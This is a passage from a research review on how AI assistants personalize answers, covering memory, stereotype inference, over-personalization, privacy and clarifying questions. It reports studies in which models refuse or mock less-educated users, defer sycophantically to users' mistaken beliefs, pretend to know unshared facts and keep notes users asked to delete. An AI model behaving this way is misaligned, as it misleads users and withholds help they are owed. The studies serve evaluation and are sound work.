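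Searching by embeddings worked badly. On the 895 hardest requests, which depended on age, location, or religion and culture, a standard system had to pick ten conversations out of 200, and it included the relevant one less than 1 percent of the time. The best of five systems included it about 8 percent of the time, and picking ten at random would have done so about 5 percent of the time. Embeddings did poorly because they measure how similar two texts are in subject. If a user asks for a mobile phone company, an earlier chat about British supermarkets shows which country's companies to recommend, but its subject has little in common with the request.

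Okite and colleagues deliberately chose relevant conversations that didn't resemble the request and irrelevant ones that did, so real histories should be easier to search than those in their test. Older tests, however, were too easy. In three of the four they examined, the relevant conversation was more similar to the request than a random one was in more than 90 percent of cases, so a system could do well just by matching subjects.

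Four models also received the evidence directly, which separates the ability to use it from the ability to find it. Qwen 3.5, one of the four, judged whether each answer, including its own, suited the user's trait.

| What the model received | All requests | Depends on location | Depends on professional field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 43–47% | 10% | 26% |
| 50 past conversations | 49–57% | – | – |
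| Only the relevant conversations | 70–80% | 83% | 58% |
| The trait, stated outright | 94–96% | almost 100% | 93% |

The first column gives the range across the models, and the other two give averages. Providing a full history helped surprisingly little, whereas stating the trait plainly nearly solved the problem. For a fact such as the user's country, a region setting or a one-line note may therefore be more useful than her full history. However, the statement in the test contained only the relevant trait, and a real profile would list it among many others. The models were also small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might make better use of a long history.

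Models also found the relevant conversation more often when told to rank conversations by whether they would change the answer, rather than by subject. With this instruction, the share of hard cases with the relevant conversation in the top ten rose from 13 to 35 percent for Qwen 3.5, but only from 8 to 12 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

When the models had no information about the user, they mostly answered location-dependent requests as if she lived in the United States or another Western country. They rarely asked where she lived or said that the answer depended on it. This is a stronger default than Wang and Suresh found, since most ordinary English answers in their audit didn't settle on one country. The type of request may explain the difference. Someone who asks a model to recommend a phone company "for me" expects names, and the model can't name companies without assuming a country.

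### Noticing that a preference has lapsed

Evidence can also be accurate but out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around 200 simulated users, whose histories were derived from more than a million anonymized social media actions. Each history covers 30 days of activity in six apps, including a chatbot and a calendar. The researchers compared giving a model this history as one text of about 400,000 tokens, as a short profile that the model had kept up to date, and as a searchable store of facts. They also tested coding agents that could search the files themselves.

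Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent, had the best overall score, at 53.7 percent. The test includes harder tasks, such as predicting which post a user will like next, so this score isn't the rate at which it understood requests. On ordinary chatbot requests, scores ranged from 44 to 58 percent, and GPT-5.5 with a written profile scored highest.

One task closely resembles the tax example. The user has moved to another city without saying so and asks for a local recommendation, so the assistant has to work out the new city from her recent activity. Seven of the eight setups succeeded about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 70 percent of the time. In another task, the assistant needed a personal fact that the user had never shared. The setups handled this without making something up in 47 to 89 percent of cases, so some models often acted as if they knew the fact.

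Jiang and colleagues also tested short-term interests that had ended, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 with a written profile did best, but it still relied on the outdated interest in 25.7 percent of cases. With a searchable store of facts, the same model did so in 51.4 percent. A search for facts about travel will find the cruise even after it is over, whereas a model that rewrites a profile can drop it. The agents could look up the evidence, but they still relied on outdated interests in 37 to 40 percent of cases.

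These failures matter because most interests don't lapse. Of the 1,554 interests the researchers followed, 77 percent grew stronger through repetition and 13 percent faded. An assistant that quickly discarded old evidence would make more mistakes with the first group than it avoided with the second. Thirty days is also short compared with the years some people have used ChatGPT, so the test provides little evidence about slower changes, such as a new career.

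Whether a fact about a user is out of date can depend on the request. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The assistant should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi but might still keep a record that she used to live there. If she then asks when her tax return is due, the record matters because she may have to file one in India for the part of the year before she left. If the assistant's memory includes dates, it can tell that she might mean either country, but if "Chicago" has replaced "Delhi", it will have only the American deadline to consider.

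## When does personalization do harm?

Personalization can go wrong even when an assistant has plenty of evidence about a user. The assistant may infer something from one of her habits that is true of most people who share it but not of her, or it may use a fact about her that is true but irrelevant to her request. A population default avoids both mistakes because it doesn't use information about the individual.

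### Guessing who the user is

In implicit personalization, a model infers a user's traits from incidental cues, such as spelling or hobbies, and adjusts its answers to fit. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how far stereotypes drive these inferences. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations used only neutral items, such as bread, while others used items that people associate with a particular gender, race, age group or social class. In one example, a user says he is a man, but the model comes to treat him as a woman after he asks about designing clothes.

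The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent when the items were neutral.

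When a user asked directly about a trait, the models' answers rarely showed these inferences, naming the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked Llama 3.1 for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Users may therefore learn very little by asking an assistant what it has assumed.

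When users stated their identity at the start, the effect was smaller but didn't always disappear. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe for Gemma 2 predicted the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and the stated group 24 to 39 percent. The effect on the answers was smaller. Only Gemma 2 consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, in an extra 8 to 26 percent of answers. Even so, a model that gives a hobby more weight than a user's stated identity is ignoring the better evidence, which Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals rules out.

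### Correcting the inference

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández also used the probes to correct the models. They pushed each model toward the stated group by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for that group to the model's activations. Afterward, each model rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77 percent of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Too large a multiple produced answers that consisted only of the group's name.

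The method failed for users who had said nothing about themselves. Pushing the model toward "no information" generally made its answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. So the method helps people who disclose their identity but not those who would rather keep it private.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried removing a cue's influence on a model's answers. They compared the activations of five models on conversations with and without cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, then asked for five film recommendations. The recommendations tended to change more when the difference in activations was larger, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing this difference while the model wrote its answer was up to nine times as effective as telling it to ignore demographics. On one model, that instruction sometimes made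 the recommendations change more.

Removing one trait's influence without disturbing another was much harder. In conversations with cues for two traits, it worked in only 3 of 18 settings. In the best case, the share of gender-stereotyped films in Mistral's suggestions fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of race-stereotyped films barely changed. A viewer who wants suggestions suited to her age but not her gender couldn't rely on this method. Yan and colleagues also note that some adaptation is useful, since a child should get films suitable for children.

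Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, but cues associated with white users changed no model's recommendations. This may be because the models' default list already resembles what they would recommend to a white viewer. If so, turning off implicit personalization would give everyone a population default that is itself biased.

### From artificial users to real ones

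Earlier work suggested that information about the user could make a model's answers less accurate. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. When the biography described someone with little education or weaker English, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions than they were without a biography. Claude refused to answer less-educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography, and 44 percent of its refusals to less-educated users were condescending or mocking.

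Neplenbroek and colleagues report that another early study, by Anjali Kantharuban and others, found that chatbots' neighborhood and college suggestions were a worse match for where Black users actually live and study than for where white users do.

The models in these studies are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they used, mostly written by a language model, may exaggerate the results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 real chatbot conversations. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared three newer models' answers across groups of users.

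The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged about $360 a year. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was equivalent to about 2.5 answers out of 50. The artificial tests therefore seem to be a poor guide to the size of the problem in ordinary use. The study measured differences in advice, not mistakes, so it doesn't settle whether newer models still give some groups less accurate answers. English proficiency was one of the traits that models could infer best, so weaker English could still affect the answers people get.

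### Using facts where they don't belong

In those conversations, what a person had been talking about mattered more than who she was. Recommended salaries for the same jobs differed by up to $20,000 depending on the earlier conversation. Talking about luxury travel tended to raise the figure, and talking about a tight budget or a job search lowered it. The questions already specified the job, the location and the applicant's experience, so these topics shouldn't have affected the recommendation.

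Personalization can disadvantage a group even if the model doesn't guess who belongs to it. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

Memory creates more opportunities for this mistake because it carries facts into later conversations. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call the mistake over-personalization. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories and tested six models, each with four memory systems and without memory. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, and a good answer wouldn't mention food.

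On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references. A model without memory can hardly fail this part of the test, so the difference between memory systems is more informative. The simplest system, which only searched past conversations, scored higher than those that built summaries or profiles. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers sycophancy and repetitive answers, memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 percent.

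The problem seemed to arise because the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the request, after adjusting for length. Filtering or condensing the notes before they reached the model raised scores by up to 20 percent, but the most effective methods often made the model worse at recalling facts it needed.

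*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. It tested 18 models on 500 requests, each accompanied by 4 to 16 notes about an invented user. The median failure rate was 53 percent on the 200 requests where the notes were irrelevant, 98 percent on the 200 where they contained beliefs or traits that shouldn't affect an objective answer, and 16.5 percent on the 100 where the model needed a note to answer well. The table shows results for five of the models.

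| Failure rate | Used an irrelevant note | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Missed a useful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

These rates overstate how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and on the first two tests they counted a model as failing if even one of its three answers was bad. If each answer had an independent 22 percent chance of being bad, that rule alone would give a failure rate of 53 percent. The comparison between models is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely missed a useful note and used irrelevant ones much less often than Gemini 3 Pro did, so a model can use memory well without mentioning it everywhere.

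One common mistake was to apply the user's traits to someone else. If a note correctly says that a user lives in Leeds and she asks when her brother has to file his taxes, an assistant might assume that he lives in Britain too, though the note is only about her.

Stricter filtering reduces failures from irrelevant notes but makes the model miss more useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only notes that closely resembled the request, failures from irrelevant notes fell from 50 percent to zero, but the rate of missed useful notes rose from 20 to 97 percent. This fits Okite and colleagues' finding that the most useful evidence often concerns a different subject from the request. The trade-off was milder when a second model chose the notes. Failures from irrelevant notes fell to 31 percent, and missed notes rose from 19 to 27 percent.

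*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising remedy. It introduces MemGate, a small trained filter that compares each note with the request and gives less weight to the parts that don't suit it. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use other software, MemGate cut the rate of failures caused by irrelevant notes from 27 to 3.5 percent. The agent's score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

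### Agreeing with what the user once said

Zhang and colleagues also ran PersistBench's sycophancy cases with functioning memory systems, which had to find the notes on their own. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 19.3 percent without memory and between 37.5 and 44.9 percent with it. (Averaging the individual results in their table gives slightly different figures with memory, from 39.8 to 45.1 percent.) Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5 percent to about 8 percent, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B's rose from 30.5 percent to between 76.5 and 90 percent.

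In *PersistBench* itself, the closely related GPT-5.2 failed 59 percent of these cases. That study gave the model every note and used a different model as judge, so we can't treat a failure rate from one test as a fixed property of a model. The increase in failures when memory is switched on is better evidence because the rest of the test stays the same.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7 percent of moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 18 to 41 percent when given only the notes that three commercial memory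 systems had made from it. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent.

The main problem seems to be what the notes leave out. Mem0, the system with the highest rate on moral questions, mostly kept what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. Its rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). If the user then accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent, and the rates for the other two systems also fell, to about 6 percent.

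Memory could also improve answers. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, the model switched to the right answer on about 40 percent of science questions and most moral ones. So the notes pulled the model toward the user's view whether or not it was correct.

Some of the change on moral questions may come from how the model interpreted them rather than from sycophancy. "Which of these actions is right?" can mean right by common standards or by the standards of the person asking, and a note about her moral views makes the second reading more plausible. The questions came from stories on which most people agree, but the model might still have answered the question it thought she meant. This explanation doesn't work for the science questions, where memory had a much smaller effect.

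Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 41 to 12.8 percent when a prose summary of both sides of the conversation replaced its short notes. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose from 73.6 to 75.7 percent. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend the method for commercial products yet, because it can't reconcile old summaries with new information.

It also matters when the user takes back what she said. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested agents that decide what to save. A user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the researchers checked whether the agent relied on it in the next. Agents relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of cases when they had saved it and in 35.6 percent when they hadn't. Part of this gap could arise because agents save the claims they were already likely to rely on, but a gap of 28 points remained when the researchers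 compared runs of the same task.

Retracting a claim after the agent had saved it helped little. Mao and colleagues tested remedies only on MiniMax-M3, where a retraction lowered the failure rate from about 37 to 34 percent, and asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to about 31 percent. Retractions worked much better in Bensal and colleagues' test, probably because users changed their minds before the system had made its notes.

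Newer models relied on the user's claim less often. GPT-5.5 did so in 53 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the agent software, and GPT-6 Sol in 13 to 15 percent. But saving a claim still made the latest generation of models much more likely to rely on it. They relied on 41 percent of saved claims and 17 percent of unsaved ones.

### Narrower answers

Personalization can give each user a narrower view of a subject even when the assistant says nothing false. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT information about two invented Americans through its memory or custom instructions. One held typical Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programs, and the other held typical Democratic views. The researchers then asked eight questions that weren't directly about those topics. ChatGPT mentioned the economy and local matters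 more often in its answers for the first person, and democracy and global matters more often in its answers for the second.

If someone asks what the government's priorities should be, she hasn't said whether she wants an argument she will agree with or an overview of the options. An assistant that infers from her opinion on guns that she wants the argument makes that choice for her, and she may never notice what it left out. The study is weak evidence of how common this is, because it was small and used GPT-4o, now an old model. ChatGPT's answers for the Democrat with custom instructions were the closest to its answers for a user it had no information about, so turning personalization off wouldn't necessarily give everyone a politically neutral answer.

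Hu and colleagues found that memory also narrowed models' answers to different questions about a user's interests. The answers became more similar, often returning to the same few facts about her. A user who once mentioned camping might be offered a camping trip whenever she asks for ideas for a weekend, a birthday or a family holiday. Each suggestion may be good, but she'll see fewer that she hadn't already thought of.

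### Privacy and control

Most of the memories that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT had been saved without the user asking, and some contained health data. Storing such facts is a privacy risk, and so is repeating them in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a note about a medical condition that resurfaces when the user is writing a work email. She may have been happy to share her condition with the assistant but not with her manager. Pulipaka and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the setting it came from and the one it enters.

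Users also have limited control over what an assistant writes about them. In 38.8 percent of Mao and colleagues' runs, the agent recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled part of the user's philosophy. In a quarter of runs, it didn't record that the claim came from the user. After users spent two turns asking MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete a note, about three quarters of the saved claims remained.

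Getting an assistant to remember something can be just as hard. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their invented users' opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times, but it saved none of them. It saved a view on abortion only after a longer discussion, then saved views on diversity programs and gun control after one mention. OpenAI has since added a page for correcting memories, which should help with notes users can see, but not with guesses the model makes while answering and doesn't save.

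In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argue that personalization needs limits. They accept that it could make models more useful and weaken the influence of the few developers who now set norms for everyone. But they warn that without limits, it could lead to large-scale profiling, invasions of privacy, stronger biases and the exploitation of vulnerable people. In an earlier paper, they proposed a three-layer system in which governments would set the outer limits, companies could add restrictions, and users would make choices within them.

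For vague requests, a company could let a user choose her default country and whether she prefers short answers, but stop the assistant from guessing her religion or changing facts to match her politics. Companies would then decide much of what counts as acceptable personalization, even though personalization was supposed to reduce their influence. Kirk and colleagues leave open who should set the limits. The case for a limit is clearest where it protects something the user couldn't easily check herself, such as whether an answer is accurate or what the assistant has inferred about her.

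### Does personalization rescue minority users?

An assistant that reads vague requests the way most users mean them will repeatedly misread the same people. Personalization is meant to help those people, and it can when a user has stated the relevant fact. But when the assistant has to guess, it often guesses wrong about the people who most need that help.

In a 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer seven traits of real users from one conversation per user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always guessing the most common group would have scored 73.2. It guessed too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 or native speakers of English. An assistant that relied on such guesses would still give many minority users the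 majority's answer, while appearing to have tailored it to them.

A longer history would probably improve the guesses, and the seven traits didn't include the country where someone pays tax. But even a fairly good cue works less well for people who don't fit the usual pattern. The table groups the 1,000 people who asked about their tax return by their spelling, using the same invented frequencies as before.

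| Files in | Uses British spelling | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 576 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 60 |
| Canada | 40 | 60 |
| Australia | 60 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 234 | 766 |

Suppose the assistant gives the British deadline to everyone who uses British spelling and the American deadline to everyone else. It misreads 334 people, compared with 400 if it ignores spelling. Using spelling gives 90 more British users the right deadline, but it gives the wrong one to 24 Americans, such as the man who grew up in Leeds and now files in Ohio. The other 310 users are misread either way, including 60 British users who don't use British spelling.

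Personalization can leave some people worse off even when it improves the average. Suppose a question does 1 unit of harm and a misreading does 3, so the assistant should ask unless it is at least 67 percent sure. Without looking at spelling, it is only 60 percent sure that a user files taxes in the US, so it asks all 1,000 users for their country. With spelling, it is 75 percent sure about the 766 who don't use British spelling, so it gives them the US deadline and asks only the other 234. The average harm per user falls from 1.0 to about 0.8, but 190 people who would have been asked now get the wrong date. A British user among them could prevent this by adding "I file in the UK" to her custom instructions, but she would have to know that the assistant was going by her spelling.

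## When should an assistant ask, or state its assumption?

A British user who gets the American deadline can't correct the assistant's guess about her country if she doesn't know it guessed. Explicit deference avoids this by showing her there is a choice. The assistant can ask before acting, answer and state its assumption, give several labeled answers, or pause before a step it can't undo. These options burden different people.

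### Who pays

Asking before acting makes every user stop to answer, including those a guess would have served. This is worse for a user who has handed over a long task and gone to lunch, because she may return an hour later to find the question waiting and nothing done.

When an assistant states its assumption, most of the extra work falls on the minority of users it is wrong for, who have to notice it, write back and wait for a second answer. The assistant also has to name the detail that might be wrong. If a user asks when their tax return is due, "Assuming a standard return, it's 15 April" is honest but gives a British user no sign that the date is for US taxes.

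If an assistant gives several answers, each labeled with the interpretation it fits, everyone has more to read, and the amount grows with the number of interpretations. Only people whose interpretation is missing have to write back. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, distinguish this from a long answer that blends the interpretations. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and no single database query gives both results. The assistant can write two queries and say which interpretation each one fits.

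An assistant can do all the work that is easy to undo, then wait for the user's approval before an irreversible step. If a user tells it to book a flight to Rochester, it could find a flight, fill in her name and show her "Rochester, New York, $240" before it pays. She can judge a concrete plan more easily than an abstract question, but the search is wasted if she meant Rochester, Minnesota. The user's willingness to risk a mistake doesn't settle whether the assistant should pause, because an irreversible mistake can also hurt people outside the conversation, such as someone who receives a text message meant for somebody else.

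The best way to handle a vague request also depends on the device and the situation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, point out that a list of readings is awkward on a small screen or through a speaker, while someone at a desk may prefer a list to a conversation, so the same user might want a question in the car and a list at work.

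### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions originally from Google searches, 575 of which had more than one reading. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions, they almost never pointed out the ambiguity. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. With Wikipedia passages attached, the models answered ambiguous questions more accurately (55 percent on average, up from 46) but asked for clarification even less often, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable.

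The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments may reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The second test instructed them to answer directly, which discourages questions. Su and Cardie sorted the replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that stated its assumption counted as an answer. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

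Telling a model that it may ask can make a large difference. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* that six models rarely asked by default. They then had each model write ten answers to a question and study them before choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. A model has reason to ask if its answers address different readings of the question, and to decline if they contradict each other on the facts.

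Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the questions it didn't decline rose from 59 percent to between 68 and 70 percent. It reached 67 percent when given instructions explaining the three options but not the ten answers, so the instructions account for most of the gain. The ten answers helped Qwen3-14B much more, raising its accuracy from 43 percent with the instructions alone to between 59 and 64 percent, mainly because it declined questions it would have got wrong.

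Models can also ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play a shop assistant. In a typical request, a customer asks "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model asked a question on 52 percent of the requests that could refer to only one item, and asked nothing on 74 percent of those that could refer to several. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as offering to add an item to the cart.

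More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above "low", apparently because the extra reasoning went into writing a better answer. But in an earlier study of building instructions, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025), reasoning seemed to make questions more frequent and more relevant.

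### When the user doesn't know either

Sometimes the user's words are clear but the situation she describes isn't. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about puzzling behavior by a date, teacher, boss or friend. In one, a supervisor has been "unusually cold" in two meetings, and the user asks whether she is overthinking it. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025 and judged that only 9 of the 72 replies left the situation open. Many of the others used words like "maybe" but still built toward one explanation.

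That result depends on a strict standard. Only 29 replies, or 40 percent, gave a single account of what had happened. Many of the rest failed because their advice, in the researchers' view, assumed one explanation. For example, Gemini suggested talking gently to a friend who hadn't repaid a debt, which seems sensible whether the friend forgot or was avoiding the subject. One author classified all the replies, so another reader might well have judged more of them open to more than one explanation.

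A clarifying question wouldn't help much here because the user doesn't know why her supervisor was cold. The assistant could give two or three labeled explanations and say what further evidence would support each.

### When people ask

People leave many ambiguities alone too. Madge and colleagues studied 100 conversations between pairs of people playing the building game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who couldn't. The conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, but the researchers found only one that came close to being about an earlier ambiguous "this" or "that". Often the exact meaning didn't matter, as when an architect said "that's perfect".

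Builders asked instead about the task, such as whether they were going to repeat a pattern with orange and yellow blocks. Language models given the same conversations asked more questions about ambiguous wording and fewer about the task. Their questions were sometimes useful. When one architect referred to "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A model at the same point asked which of two places the architect meant.

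Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to imagine following unclear instructions. Participants rated themselves less likely to ask which object someone meant than to ask how or by when to do something. One reason may be that there are usually only a few objects to choose from.

In Tsvilodub and colleagues' model, people first consider whether their best available action is good enough, and ask a question only if it isn't. This would explain why participants with a short list of drinks tended to recite it, since that works well whatever the customer likes.

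These habits are an imperfect guide for assistants. A Minecraft block is easy to remove, and the architect can watch the builder and say "not that one". But someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill may see only the result. She would be better off if the assistant asked about an ambiguous name, even where a builder would have guessed.

### Judging the end of the conversation

Ordinary preference training can discourage clarifying questions because raters usually judge one reply at a time, before anyone has answered the question and its benefit can be seen. For example, when an American rater compares two replies to a question about the tax deadline, "15 April" gives her the answer, while "Which country?" requires her to reply first.

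Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed a remedy in their 2024 paper *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. As M R and colleagues describe it, the method simulates users who mean different things by the same request and has them answer possible clarifying questions. Training then favors the question that best helps the model work out what each user meant. For the tax request, answering "15 April" gives the right date to 600 of 1,000 simulated users, while asking "Which country?" before answering gives the right date to all of them.

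Berant and colleagues added prices for questions and words. Their model receives both prices along with the request and learns to maximize

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Suppose a question costs 20 points and a word costs 0.1. Listing four tax deadlines in 20 words then costs 2 points and raises expected accuracy from 60 to 95, so it beats both guessing and asking. If each word costs 5 points, as it might through a speaker, the list costs 100 and asking is best.

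The researchers generated many conversations between the assistant and a simulated user, then trained the assistant on the most successful ones. Because a guess can match what the simulated user meant by luck, they chose the sequence of moves with the best average result across all the readings of a request. But they treated those readings as equally likely, which could teach a model to ask too often when nearly everyone means the same thing.

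The table shows how often three models asked at different prices in a test on search questions.

| Price of a question | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, and Gemini 3 Flash adjusted only moderately. The trained model, Gemma 2, adjusted better despite being much smaller, so this skill seems to depend more on training than on general ability. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model asked for clarification 43 percent of the time and scored 66 for accuracy, while an untrained version that always asked scored 63. Part of this gain probably came from learning to write answers in the expected format.

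### Planning questions without training

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, REVOIR, needs no special training. It lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then estimates the value of each possible question by simulating replies to it, and asks only if that value outweighs the downside of asking.

The tests of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask about them. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, it did about as well as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions.

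A language model again simulated the user. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

### Learning which questions to ask, and when to stop

M R and colleagues rewarded their model for recovering missing information. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final version. Their study with 76 people found that better training led to fewer but longer questions.

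With the same number of questions, that share rose from 28 percent before training to 78 percent after. When the model couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference (15 percent before and 14 after), so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

It was worse at deciding when it had asked enough. Models that could choose when to stop asking stopped too early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per missing detail. Practice with simulated users who lost patience didn't clearly help. With real people, the trained assistant's pictures moved about twice as far toward the target on an automatic similarity score as the untrained assistant's, but both changes were small.

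Khebour and Krishnaswamy could study when to stop asking more precisely because they had calculated how many questions each request in their shop needed. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is therefore 20 times the deduction for a question, so the assistant should ask when it is less than 95 percent sure. The untrained model averaged 0.49 points, less than the 0.58 it would have earned by never asking.

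A model that learned to imitate an ideal questioner scored 0.94. Further training with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, did not improve it. In one run, the model largely stopped asking second questions. The researchers' method, BACE, leaves the language model unchanged and has it draft both a question and an answer. A small added component learns which one to send.

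BACE also scored 0.94. It did better than imitation mainly on the few requests that needed three or more questions, where it stopped at the right time in 83 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for imitation. But the test made the first decision unusually easy. Every model received a list of the items the customer might mean, so a list with only one item meant that no question was needed. A real assistant would have to work out the possibilities itself.

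### Learning to label several readings

Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to list the readings of a request together with their answers. Training required only requests with several valid answers, which arise naturally when annotators disagree. Nobody had to write out the readings or clarifying questions.

The reward for an ambiguous request is the share of valid answers that the model gives. For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct. If a request has two valid answers, giving one earns 0.5 and giving both earns 1. If a request has only one valid answer, adding a wrong answer to the right one cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5.

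In tests on conversational questions and database requests, the model covered more of the valid answers than the methods it was compared with. People who checked its output confirmed that the stated readings fit the answers. But the reward has no penalty for extra readings when a request is ambiguous, so a model could learn to pad its lists. Padded lists take longer to read, and Berant and colleagues' penalty for each word would discourage them. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five readings and suggest that asking a question may work better when there are more.

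### Needless questions

One objection to asking is that it tires people, often for no benefit. *CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) measured how often an ambiguity matters in questions about cancer genetics. For example, "How common are TP53 mutations in lung adenocarcinoma?" could mean a count of patients or of tissue samples, and could cover all mutations that alter a protein or only those that cut it short.

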